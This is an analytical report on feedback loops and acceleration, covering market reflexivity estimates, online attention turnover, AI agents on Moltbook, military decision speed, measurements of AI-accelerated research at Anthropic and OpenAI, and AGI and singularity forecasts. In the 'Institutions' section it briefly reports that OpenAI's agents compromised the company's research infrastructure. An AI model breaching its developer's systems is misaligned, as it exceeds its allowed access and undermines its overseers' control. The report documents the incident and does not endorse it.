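To test this explanation, Hardiman and colleagues simulated markets in which n was always exactly 1 and only the fastest reactions became faster. When they applied Filimonov and Sornette's method to the simulated data, it produced a steadily rising n that looked much like the published one.

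If they are right, reactions became much faster but not more numerous. The shortest reaction time in their estimates fell at a pace not far from Moore's law, yet each price change triggered as many others as before. There were about as many price changes in 2009 as in 1999, even though trading had grown from 7,000 transactions a day in 1998 to 148,000 in 2009 by Filimonov and Sornette's count.

Filimonov and Sornette (2013), in *Apparent criticality and calibration issues in the Hawkes self-excited point process model*, replied that long periods have the opposite fault. Two months include both busy and quiet days, and fitting the model can wrongly attribute a busy day's activity to a long chain of reactions. When they simulated events that never triggered one another but whose average rate sometimes changed, the fitted n was close to 1, although the true value was 0.

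*Hawkes processes in finance* (2015) describes a simpler estimate of n that illustrates the problem. It compares the variance of the number of events with the average number. If the expected number is the same every day, the variance equals the average when events are independent and is 100 times the average when n is 0.9. But if events are independent and the expected number is 1,000 on half of all days and 2,000 on the other half, the variance is about 168 times the overall average. The estimate of n is then 0.92, even though no event is a reaction to another.

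Estimates from short periods miss slow reactions, and those from long periods count changes in background conditions as reactions, so the true level of n remains uncertain. Both teams agree that short-term reactions increased, which supports step 2 of the argument better than step 1. But even Filimonov and Sornette's estimates stop rising in 2007, while high-frequency trading was still growing quickly. Neither team measured interaction density, so their results can't show whether it caused the changes they found.

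### Shorter fads

Public attention has also sped up, at least online. *Accelerating dynamics of collective attention* (Lorenz-Spreen, Mønsted and colleagues, 2019) used about 43 billion tweets to track the 50 most popular hashtags in every hour. A hashtag stayed in the top 50 for 17.5 hours on average in 2013 and 11.9 hours in 2016. Topics rose and fell more steeply, but their peaks were no higher.

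The same broad pattern appeared in Google searches, Reddit discussions, four decades of cinema ticket sales and phrases from a century of books. It was negligible in visits to Wikipedia articles and citations of physics papers. Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues suggest that popularity matters less in systems built around knowledge. This exception is a problem for the larger argument, because science and reference works are where one would most hope to see faster reactions increase capability.

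Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues explain the speedup with a model in which topics compete for a fixed amount of attention. A new topic grows because people imitate each other. As they consume more about it, they get bored, and other topics replace it. For a topic on its own, the height of its peak depends on the rate at which people produce content divided by the rate at which they consume it. If both rates go up by a third, the topic reaches the same peak in three-quarters of the time and gets a quarter less attention in total.

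Raising the two rates together from 9 to 12, in the model's units, was enough to reproduce the changes on Twitter. Tweets with top-50 hashtags did double in the sample, from two million a week in late 2013 to four million by the end of 2016. But Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues couldn't measure the model's rates directly, and Twitter also changed how it ranked tweets during this period. The good fit shows that more content could have produced the whole effect, but other causes remain possible.

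In this model, faster turnover results from limited attention. The number of topics that pass through the top 50 can keep growing even if people spend no more time reading, because each topic gets less time. This is acceleration in one of Rosa's senses, since topics go out of date sooner, but it doesn't require anyone to learn more.

### AI agents on Moltbook

When Moltbook opened in January 2026, some observers saw a possible "liftoff" moment for AI agents, according to *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026). The early numbers encouraged them. The site reported more than 1.5 million sign-ups by 2 February (*Let There Be Claws*, 2026). A homepage image in *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) shows 2.8 million agents, 1.5 million posts and 12 million comments.

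That comes to about half a post and four comments per registered agent. De Marzo and colleagues' data cover only about 185,000 active agents over eight months, so most accounts probably did little or nothing after signing up.

Counting posts can't show whether anything accumulated. Moltbook has the features that made Wikipedia work in Heylighen's account. Posts last, other agents can build on them, and votes sort them. *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) followed 148,000 agents for the first month and found that these features affected their behaviour. Agents responded strongly to social rewards, and communities developed their own norms, which agents enforced on visitors from elsewhere.

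So interaction changed what the agents did, not just how much they did. But a community that settles on a norm has less left to change, and votes improve its knowledge only if agents vote for what is true or useful. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) cites a finding that the top 10 per cent of posts received 96.64 per cent of all upvotes. With so few upvotes going to other posts, a good idea could easily be overlooked, as new papers seem to be in crowded scientific fields.

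*The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* suggests that the site's agents may be producing a thin imitation of human conversation, or may have a social life of their own that looks very different from ours. Ting et al. (2026), in *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis*, likewise think that comparisons with human networks aren't very useful, because agents have different motives and styles of communication. They have a point, since an agent could read a useful tip and apply it without replying, and a good deal of learning would then not show up in the short threads that Eziz found.

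Many of these agents also work elsewhere as personal assistants or coding tools. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* compares them to programmers who visit the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow alongside their work. Researchers could test whether agents do their jobs better after using Moltbook than similar agents that never visited, and whether later visitors gain more than early ones did. Records of posts, votes and replies can't show either. The collapse in weekly activity is a discouraging sign, though, because owners would have had a good reason to keep sending their agents if visits had made them much more useful.

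### Deciding faster in war

Some military writers expect a race like the one for arbitrage profits. If one side's software can choose a target in seconds, the other side risks losing if it waits minutes for an officer's approval, so both hand more decisions to machines. In 2017 John Allen, a retired US Marine general, and the entrepreneur Amir Husain called the result "hyperwar". Some Chinese strategists have written of a "battlefield singularity", the point at which combat becomes too fast for people to follow. This would be a singularity only in the sense of a prediction horizon.

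Others, including Boyd's defenders, doubt that speed matters so much. The political scientist James Johnson argued in 2022 that AI can't reliably replace human judgement about strategy, and that its spread makes this judgement more important.

Decisions are only part of a military feedback loop. If a commander takes ten minutes to decide and a brigade takes two days to move, an instant decision shortens the whole loop by about 0.3 per cent. The case for a race to decide faster is much stronger in missile defence or cyberattacks, where action follows a decision almost immediately.

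Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who writes about autonomous weapons, fears a "flash war", in which automated forces escalate by reacting to one another before anyone can intervene. The comparison with the flash crash is reasonable, but the exchange that ran the E-mini market could stop all participants at once and had only trades to cancel. Two countries at war have no such authority over them both, so they would have to agree on pauses in advance and trust each other to keep to them.

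Nearly all of this rests on argument rather than measurement. Budish and his colleagues could track how long arbitrage opportunities lasted over several years because exchanges record every trade. There seems to be no comparable public record of how long armed forces take to decide, or of whether one side's faster decisions have led the other to speed up. Armed forces have good reason to keep such figures secret.

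## AI research as a feedback loop, and what it does to AGI timelines

AI companies use their own models to help build the next ones, and they have begun to publish figures on how fast their research is moving, whereas armed forces keep their decision times secret. If better AI speeds up research, and faster research produces better AI sooner, artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most mental work, could arrive much earlier than a steady trend would suggest.

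### Three ways for AI to improve AI

Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) divides the process into three feedback loops. In the software loop, AI systems develop better training methods, data and tools, which are used to make better AI systems. In the chip technology loop, AI designs faster chips, and companies use them to train more capable AI. In the chip production loop, AI and robots also do the physical work, from mining materials to building and running the factories.

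| Loop | Main delay | Chance that it keeps accelerating on its own | Room to grow before physical limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About three months to train a new leading model | 50% | A trillion-fold |
| Chip technology | Many months to refit factories and produce the new chips | 65% | A million-fold |
| Chip production | Years to build new factories | 80% | 100,000-fold, using energy available on earth |

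Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, calls these numbers very rough. The last column refers to effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for how well the software uses it.

Forethought expects companies to automate the software loop first, then chip design, then chip production. Software comes first because AI companies can record how their own staff work, and software needs no physical testing. Chip design is harder to automate because engineers pass much of their knowledge from person to person and have to test their designs physically. Chip production also needs capable robots, and robotics has progressed slowly.

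The loop that could start soonest is therefore the least likely to keep accelerating. Forethought gives the software and chip technology loops together a 75 per cent chance of continuing to accelerate, and all three loops together a 90 per cent chance. These estimates apply once AI does all the work in the loop, and they leave out regulation, conflict and other human obstacles, so the real chance is lower.

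### When a loop speeds up

Replacing researchers with AI would speed up progress at first, but progress could then slow again. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) explains that a loop keeps accelerating only if doubling the research input more than doubles the output. This condition is equivalent to λ > β in Jones's equation.

The evidence for software is mixed. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimated how many times efficiency doubles when research input doubles. The estimates were 0.8 for chess programs, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.4 for image recognition and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. Tom Davidson of Forethought and the economist Thomas Houlden also counted improvements in capability, and allowed for the limited computing power available for experiments. Their estimate was 1.2, with a range from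 0.4 to 3.6.

At 1.2, each doubling of input takes 13 per cent less time than the last, so after ten doublings input is growing four times as fast. At 0.4, each doubling takes 52 per cent longer, and at 3.6 it takes 84 per cent less time. The range runs from a brief spurt of growth to an explosion, and Forethought's figure of 50 per cent fairly reflects how little the data rule out.

Chip research has a much better record. Each doubling of research input has produced roughly five doublings of computing power per dollar, which agrees with the β of about 0.2 implied by Bloom and colleagues' chip data. Forethought lowers this to 3, because human thinking makes up only about 60 per cent of the input to chip research. It then raises the figure to 6, because better chips also allow companies to train more capable models, and cuts it to 4, because the easiest improvements are gone. Some experts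 think current chip designs are close to fundamental limits, which would lower the figure further. The adjustments are guesses, but they would have to be badly wrong for the true figure to be below 1.

The figure for chip production starts at exactly 1 because doubling the number of robots doubles how many robots they can build. Any improvement in the robots raises the figure, and scarce materials lower it.

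When several loops run together, Forethought adds up their figures. Two loops at 0.7 would each fade on their own but could accelerate together. Ord's theorem still rules out singular growth as long as training a model or building a factory takes some minimum time. Forethought expects an S-shaped curve in any case, with a theoretical top speed about 100 times the recent one. At that speed, effective training compute would double roughly every day instead of every three months.

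### A narrower claim than the one about society

None of this requires decision-makers to affect one another more often. One company could run the software loop with its own model on its own computers, much as Good's machine could improve itself in isolation. Faster AI research would therefore make an intelligence explosion more plausible, but it would not show that denser interaction across society speeds up change.

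Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, has the best evidence of acceleration but is restricting what it shares with rivals. It let outside evaluators study its research in 2026 but removed most of their key evidence before publication. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints a post in which co-founder Sam McCandlish explained that publishing the causes of the speedup could provide "a roadmap for others to go faster". If he is right, sharing those causes would speed up the whole field, as the argument from interacting decision-makers predicts, but Anthropic's own acceleration happened without such sharing.

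Companies also react to one another by competing. Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* argues that industrial and international competition was probably the biggest cause of AI progress in 2025, ahead of any technical feedback. Competition can raise spending and shorten schedules, which would speed up the software loop in every company.

Interaction can also slow AI development. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on all leading AI companies to slow down. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Nvidia's chief executive and President Trump disagreed. Rivals that watch each other closely may find it easier to agree on a pause as well as to race.

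### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The most thorough outside measurement is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a Californian nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's internal data and held about 15 interviews between 12 August and 29 October. It took no payment, as Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) notes, but Anthropic could remove anything from the report that wasn't already public.

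METR's main published measure is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests into one scale. On Epoch AI's own version, the best models have improved by a steady 14 points a year since September 2024. METR estimates that, on Anthropic's version, Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

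The estimate depends on how METR did the analysis. Bot Mutiny reports that other choices gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including every developer's models gave 1.4. METR offers two explanations for the 1.4 figure. The scores of Anthropic's older models may be too low, or Anthropic's models may be less specialised for tests than other companies' models.

The newest models also matter a great deal. Anthropic's documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model had put the acceleration at 1.7. METR's figure is higher because it includes models that Anthropic hadn't released, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone would fit a different account, with one sudden jump and otherwise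 no change of pace. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, another name for AI improving AI.)

METR is confident that the acceleration didn't come from faster growth in training compute. It attributes most of it, perhaps 80 per cent, to AI's help with research, but thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. If 80 per cent is right, AI's help alone would have Anthropic progressing roughly 1.7 times as fast as before, compared with 1.9 times from all causes together. AI mostly helped people do research and made few important contributions by itself.

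METR's findings call for caution, partly because Anthropic removed the estimates of algorithmic progress and the details of possible bottlenecks, so the public can't check them. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* also mentions disagreements within METR's team. The index covers tasks with answers that are easy to check, and AI may be improving less at messier work. Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent speedup look larger. But METR could also have underestimated the change, since some growth rates have risen further and the index has at times understated growth in practical effects.

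METR concludes, partly from evidence it couldn't publish, that Anthropic is improving its models at about twice the earlier rate on well-specified tasks, though it wouldn't be surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. In a public report in August, Anthropic had said that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the private version of that report expressed less certainty, and METR calculated from it that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

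Unlike data on trades and posts, which measure activity, METR's data measure capability. METR found that the rate of improvement was rising, probably because the company was using the results of earlier improvement. A feedback loop should produce this kind of acceleration. But METR has only a year of data on the faster period, so it can't tell whether the rate rose once or is still rising.

### Faster tasks and faster progress

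OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimated how often the company's agents finish research tasks without help. From March to October, their estimated success rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks that would take four to eight hours.

Success rates varied widely by type of task. Agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing software to run finished models for users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* also gives rates of 58 per cent for analysis and 43 per cent for research infrastructure.

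OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over to agents. Suppose agents succeed at 80 per cent of easy tasks and 10 per cent of hard ones. If the share of easy tasks rises from a fifth to a half, the average success rate rises from 24 to 45 per cent without any improvement in the agents. But in September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) found that researchers were delegating longer and more complex work, which would hide some of the agents' improvement.

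The figures look less dramatic the closer they get to measuring overall progress.

| Measure | Reported change |
|---|---|
| Running time of agents per researcher, OpenAI | 11-fold increase |
| Staff's own estimates of their productivity, Anthropic | About 12 times what it would be without AI |
| Unaided success on two- to four-hour tasks, OpenAI | Doubled in seven months |
| Capability index, Anthropic | Rising 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025 |
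| Capability index, OpenAI | Rising 1.2 times as fast as Epoch AI's estimate for leading models |

The last row comes from iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). On OpenAI's internal version of the index, its leading models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with Epoch AI's figure of 14 points a year since late 2024. The comparison is loose because the periods overlap and the versions of the index may differ. Still, it suggests much less acceleration than METR found at Anthropic, even though OpenAI's agents were doing far more work.

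A large speedup on some tasks can produce only a small speedup overall. If AI does half the necessary work 12 times as fast and leaves the other half unchanged, the whole job takes 54 per cent as long, so progress is about 1.8 times as fast. Even if AI did the first half instantly, progress would only double. OpenAI makes the same point about its own figures, and expects the main bottlenecks to become computing power and the tasks hardest to automate.

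The staff estimates are probably too high. They come from quick Slack polls, which METR treats as very weak evidence. A survey report by METR (2026) explains that such numbers can mislead when people use AI for extra jobs that it does quickly but that weren't worth doing before. Someone who needed two charts and now makes twenty in the same time is working ten times as fast, but the value of their work has risen by much less than that.

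OpenAI got a more modest estimate by asking 101 research staff what they would give up for three months to keep their most advanced coding agents. The median answer was 40 per cent of their team or 30 per cent of its computing power. If 60 people with agents are worth 100 without them, agents make each person about 1.7 times as valuable. Most people are poor at hypothetical choices, but this one at least made the staff weigh agents against something else they wanted.

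Code output is even harder to interpret. Anthropic reports that its Mythos model led its staff to merge eight times as many lines of code, but METR (2026) cautions that code output is difficult to relate to research productivity. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, thinks the increase is still informative, though not all his colleagues agree. If researchers spent half their time on code, and progress needed code and other work in fixed proportions, then even instant coding could only double the amount of useful code. An eightfold rise therefore means either that code can partly replace other work or that much of the extra code has little value. One reader suggested that teams now test more ideas but find good ones about as often as before.

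In September 2026 Anthropic also estimated that Claude had led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. The estimate relied on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people still supervised the work. The critic Nathan Calvin includes the figure in a list of concerns about the company that Mowshowitz reprints in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

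If that 26 per cent had taken people no time, and they had spent the time saved on the rest, progress would have been at most 1.35 times as fast. So work led by Claude can't explain most of a doubling. The larger part must come from help with work that people still lead, which is also what Anthropic's researchers told METR.

OpenAI staff still credit most of the important ideas to humans. For the GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra models, staff who worked on safety and on later stages of training named only ideas that came from humans. Some who worked on the main stage of training said they had developed ideas with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one said Codex had suggested important ones. Another thought his judgement of which ideas deserve attention was still better than the agents', but wasn't at all confident that this would last.

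### How feedback moves a date

Suppose AGI needs six more years of work at today's pace. If the pace doubles now and stays there, AGI arrives in three years. If the pace rises smoothly and doubles every year, AGI arrives in about 2.4 years. In that case, the work finished after T years is

(2^T − 1) / 0.693

measured in years at today's pace, and it reaches 6 when T is 2.37.

| Work left, in years at today's pace | Pace doubles once, now | Pace doubles every two years | Pace doubles every year |
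|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| 6 | 3 | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| 20 | 10 | 6.0 | 3.9 |

Whether the pace of AI research keeps rising matters little if AGI is close, but a great deal if it is far off. If AGI is close, a single immediate doubling of the pace can even bring it sooner than continued acceleration would. Continued acceleration also brings forecasts closer together. If one person thinks AGI needs 2 years of work at today's pace and another thinks it needs 20, their forecasts are 18 years apart at a constant pace, but less than three years apart if the pace doubles every year.

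Forecasters can easily count the same acceleration twice. If METR is right, Anthropic's pace has already doubled, so a forecast that AGI is six years away at the 2024 pace should shrink to about three. But a six-year forecast that extends the past year's trend already includes the doubling, and should change only if the pace rises again.

Bottlenecks can undo much of the gain. Suppose the last two of the six years are spent on building and testing that AI can't speed up. If the pace of research doubles every year, the first four years of work take 1.9 years and the building and testing still takes two, so AGI arrives after 3.9 years instead of 2.4. Further increases in research speed could never bring the total below two years.

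### Before and after AGI

Feedback can bring AGI forward only if it operates before AGI arrives. If AI gave no help with research until it could do everything, AGI would still take the full six years, even if progress afterwards were explosive. AI might instead help a great deal before then, so that AGI came early, but the remaining ideas could prove so hard that progress slowed afterwards.

Forecasts of fast progress after AGI therefore don't by themselves justify expecting AGI early. Forethought's odds of 50, 65 and 80 per cent all concern what happens once AI does the work in a loop. In another report for Forethought, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson expect progress to jump at that stage, because companies could run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human ones. Progress would then either accelerate further or fade. In 2025 Davidson and Houlden gave about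 a 60 per cent chance that automating AI research would compress more than three years of progress into one, and about a 20 per cent chance that it would compress more than ten.

Timeline forecasts can depend heavily on how much AI is expected to speed up research before coding is fully automated. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project, best known for its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, published a new model, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*. It put full automation of coding about three years later than the group's previous model did, mainly because the group now expected a smaller speedup before that point.

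METR's measurements bear on this assumption. Early acceleration was larger than many had predicted. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, according to Mowshowitz, and METR's own team hadn't expected substantial acceleration either.

Whether research accelerates before or after AGI depends on which milestone counts as AGI. An AI that can do all of an AI company's research might still be unable to run a law firm or manage a hospital. If so, automating AI research could sharply accelerate it and bring AGI in the broader sense much closer.

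### Dates and milestones

Part of the disagreement about AGI timelines comes from people forecasting different things.

| Forecaster | Date | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (2025) | Late 2026 or early 2027 | AI matches Nobel laureates in most disciplines |
| Benjamin Todd (2026) | Late 2027 | AI plausibly does nearly all of Anthropic's research, if the trend continues |
| OpenAI (2026) | March 2028 | A working automated AI researcher (a goal) |
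| Daniel Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project (2026) | Mid-2028 | AI can do all of an AI company's coding |
| Eli Lifland, AI Futures Project (2026) | Mid-2030 | The same |
| Two forecasting sites, combined (2025) | 2030 | Even odds of AGI |
| Ege Erdil (2025) | About 2045 | AI can do all remote work |
| AI academics (2023) | 2047 or 2116 | AGI, depending on the definition |

Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* traces the first forecast to advice that Anthropic gave the US government in March 2025. Todd, who writes about AI and careers, extended Anthropic's internal figures on how much research Claude leads. That share rose from under 1 to 26 per cent in six months and would soon reach 100 if it kept growing the same way, but the hardest work to automate probably comes last. The academics' two dates come from one survey, which shows how strongly a question's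 wording can affect the answer.

### The case for the software loop

The AI Futures Project's model begins with METR's "time horizon", the length of task, measured in human working time, that an AI completes in half of its attempts. It projects this forward to the point where AI can do all of a company's coding. In the model, research speeds up as AI takes over more coding and gets better at choosing experiments, so the next milestone arrives sooner.

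The date depends heavily on whether each doubling of the time horizon is assumed to take less technical progress than the last. If it does, AI reaches full automation soon. If every doubling takes the same amount, as it arguably has recently, the December model puts the automated coder in 2042. Data can't settle which assumption is right for very long tasks, because until recently METR's longest tasks took people only about 16 hours.

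In April 2026, before METR's study of Anthropic, Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their forecast dates roughly a year and a half earlier. The study's findings should strengthen their case. METR also saw no significant bottlenecks in algorithms, data or computing power that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it isn't confident in this conclusion because its view of bottlenecks changed several times during the study.

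### Computing power and experiments

Others doubt that software research can accelerate for long while the number of chips grows slowly. Researchers need computers to test their ideas, and a thousand times as many researchers with the same computers can't run a thousand times as many large experiments.

How much this matters depends on how far thinking can replace experiments. If research output rises with the square root of each, a thousand times more thinking makes research about 32 times as productive. But if every advance needs a fixed amount of computing for experiments, extra thinking adds nothing once the computers are fully occupied. In 2025 the economists Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu fitted a more flexible version of this model to data from four AI companies. They found that thinking could replace computing power quite easily in one version of their analysis, but hardly at all in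 another, which assumed that useful experiments must grow along with the leading models.

OpenAI's staff would give up 30 per cent of their computing power to keep their agents, but no more, so computing power still limits what they can do. Experiments per researcher reached a record in August 2026, but OpenAI notes that its computing power had also grown a great deal, so the increase may be due as much to chips as to agents.

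### Slower loops through the whole economy

Ege Erdil, an AI forecaster who co-founded the company Mechanize, thinks the decisive feedback runs through the whole economy. AI earns money by doing many kinds of work, the money pays for chips and power stations, and the added computing power makes AI more capable. He expects this to take longer, because factories and power stations are slow to build and AI still lacks many abilities that jobs require. In his view, AI has gained new abilities mostly by using far more computing power, and spending on chips can't keep multiplying at the recent rate.

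Erdil accepts that acceleration is possible. Forethought cites his work with Tamay Besiroglu for the argument that growth speeds up once machines can replace all human labour. He differs from Davidson mainly over whether AI can accelerate software research ahead of the rest of the economy.

The economic loop, in which more revenue pays for more computing power, has been running faster than a date of 2045 might suggest. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing eightfold a year in early 2026.

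But the growth rate of total revenue can rise even when each company's growth rate is constant. OpenAI's revenue has been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so Anthropic's share of the total is rising. If one company has revenue of 9 that triples every year, and another has revenue of 1 that grows tenfold, their combined revenue grows 3.7-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.9-fold in the third. This acceleration would end once the faster-growing company made up nearly all of the total.

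The gap between 2028 and 2045 exists mainly because the AI Futures Project expects something like a continued yearly doubling in the pace of AI research, and Erdil doesn't. Even a large disagreement about how much work remains wouldn't explain it, since twenty years of work at today's pace would take less than four years if the pace doubled every year. Another doubling at Anthropic by late 2027, without much faster growth in computing power, would be hard to reconcile with Erdil's view. If the pace stayed near today's, the strongest version of the software argument would look much weaker.

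### Institutions

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, dispute the importance of AGI as a milestone. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they give no date for AGI and expect AI to transform the economy over decades. Better methods have to become useful products, and then organisations have to change how they work, which usually takes much longer. In medicine, transport and other areas where mistakes are dangerous, people also need time to test new systems and learn to trust them.

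This argument is strong for hospitals but weaker for AI research, because an AI company can adopt its own new model the day it finishes training, with no outside customer to persuade and few rules to satisfy. That may be why acceleration has shown up first in AI research. The software feedback loop could still run fast for some time before it has much effect on the rest of the economy.

AI companies have institutional limits of their own, however. In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks, then allowed its Astra model to run only in more secure environments. In the week after the restrictions began, this kind of training used 59 per cent less computing power for Astra-class models. Researchers moved other models onto most of the freed computers, which offset about 85 per cent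 of the drop. The restrictions therefore held back the most capable model but left the total computing power used for this training almost unchanged.

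## How dated forecasts have fared and how futurists judge the claim

Most AGI timelines are recent, but people have been predicting dates for a singularity since the 1960s. Some of those dates have passed, and two more fall within the next four years.

### The main dates

I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that people would probably build an ultraintelligent machine before the end of the twentieth century, but they didn't. Vinge quoted Good's forecast in *The Coming Technological Singularity* and said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

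| Forecaster | Date | Basis | Standing in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | By 2000 | Argument, with no curve | Missed |
| Vinge | 2005 to 2030 | Steady growth in computer hardware | Open |
| Kurzweil, human-level AI | 2029 | Exponential growth in computing | Open |
| Heylighen | Around 2040 | Other people's dates | Open |
| Kurzweil, singularity | 2045 | Exponential growth in computing | Open |
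| Johansen and Sornette | 2042 to 2062 | Curves fitted to population, output and share prices | Open, but population left its curve long ago |

Vinge named years because a critic, Charles Platt, had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been promising success within thirty years for the past thirty years. Most participants at a 1992 workshop agreed with Moravec that hardware as powerful as the brain was ten to forty years away, or between 2002 and 2032. A minority thought single neurons might compute so much that machines were short by a factor of ten billion. If the minority was right, Vinge expected hardware progress to level off in the early 2000s, because people would be unable to automate the increasingly complex design work. Processor clock speeds did stall at about that time, but total computing power kept growing.

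Vinge was less sure by 2005. In a talk that year, he called the singularity "not at all a sure thing" and listed signs that it was failing to happen, such as large software projects collapsing and demand for hardware falling behind supply. One possible cause was that software might improve only with the logarithm of hardware power. Each doubling of hardware power would then improve software by the same amount, so exponential hardware growth would produce steady progress with no acceleration.

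AI systems now outperform most people at many kinds of intellectual work, including some research mathematics. But in October 2026 OpenAI's agents failed more than half of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Whether greater-than-human intelligence already exists depends on which abilities count. Vinge's range has four years left.

Kurzweil told Science Friday in 2024 that he was keeping both his dates, although he thought AI would probably pass for human before 2029. He has bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor $20,000 on the 2029 date. AI researchers and neuroscientists had objected that his schedule was highly unrealistic, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism*, but it looks much more realistic now.

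### The right date for the wrong reason

Kurzweil's prediction of how human-level AI would be built has fared worse than his date for it, 2029. He expected researchers to reverse-engineer the human brain and build AI from what they learned. In *Human-level artificial general intelligence and the possibility of a technological singularity* (2007), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel considered this one plausible scenario among others. Companies have instead trained large neural networks on text and other data, and these networks resemble the brain only loosely. Kurzweil's broader argument that cheap computing would make AI possible has held up well, but it doesn't depend on how densely people interact.

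Vinge came closer to the argument from interacting decision-makers. He listed several ways to combine people and computers, and thought the Internet was advancing fastest and might bring about a singularity first. The Internet did contribute to progress in AI, because companies trained their models on what billions of people had written there. This fits Heylighen's idea that people build on traces others leave in a shared medium. But a large library of text could have served the same purpose even if its writers had rarely reacted to one another.

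A correct date wouldn't show what caused the change. If something like a singularity happened in 2045, Kurzweil, Heylighen, and Johansen and Sornette could all say they had predicted it. Kurzweil would credit cheaper computing, Heylighen the feedback between technology and human abilities, and Johansen and Sornette the feedback between population, capital and technology. To tell these explanations apart, we would need evidence about the process itself, such as METR's measurements at Anthropic, which support the claim that there is feedback within AI development.

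It might also be hard to tell whether the 2045 forecast had come true. Kurzweil (2006) defined the singularity as a period of change so fast and far-reaching that it irreversibly alters human existence. In *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, he compared it to the event horizon of a black hole, which outsiders can't easily see past. The New Republic's *The Machines Are Proving Ray Kurzweil Right* calls his singularity hard to pin down by design. His medical forecast is easier to check. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes him as predicting that, by 2029, diligent people will get back a year of life for every year they live.

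His figures have also led readers to expect a mathematical singularity that he doesn't predict. He expected people to repeat the twentieth century's progress in 14 years, and then again in seven. Bess, in *Appendix L*, continues the halving and calls the result absurd. If the intervals started in 2000 and kept halving, they would add up to 28 years and progress would become infinite in 2028. But if the pace of progress doubles every decade, and each step is worth twenty years of progress at the pace of 2000, the steps take 12.5, 6.6, 4.5 and 3.4 years. The first two look much like halving, but the later ones shrink more slowly, and their total has no finite limit.

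### Dates from fitted curves

Heylighen based his date of about 2040, give or take a decade or two, on four other forecasts rather than on data of his own. They were Vinge's range, von Foerster's 2026, Kurzweil's 2045, and Johansen and Sornette's 2052. (Their average is 2035, taking the midpoint of Vinge's range.) His date is therefore no more reliable than theirs, and von Foerster's passed last month.

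Johansen and Sornette fitted curves to world population, estimates of world output, and share prices, including a version of the Dow Jones index extended back to 1790. A simple curve put the singularity at 2078 based on population, 2068 based on the Dow and 2067 based on the S&P index. More elaborate curves, which add waves that get shorter as the singularity approaches, led them to 2052, give or take ten years. They acknowledged that an extra adjustable term is bound to improve the fit, so the narrow range probably understates the uncertainty.

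They read the date as a change of regime. By their figures, population growth had already peaked in 1970, about 80 years before that date. They argued that the gap was only about 4 per cent of the two thousand years they studied, and that real transitions are always smoother than mathematical ones. This argument is reasonable in physics, but a forecast that allows the change to begin 80 years early is very hard to prove wrong.

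### Milestones that crowd together

Another kind of evidence is a chart showing major events, from the first stars to the Internet, arriving at ever shorter intervals. One of Kurzweil's best-known charts uses a list by Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecaster who rejects Kurzweil's conclusion. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis (2012) explains that he made the list by collecting 302 events from 15 timelines and grouping them into 28 milestones, including farming, the printing press and the Industrial Revolution.

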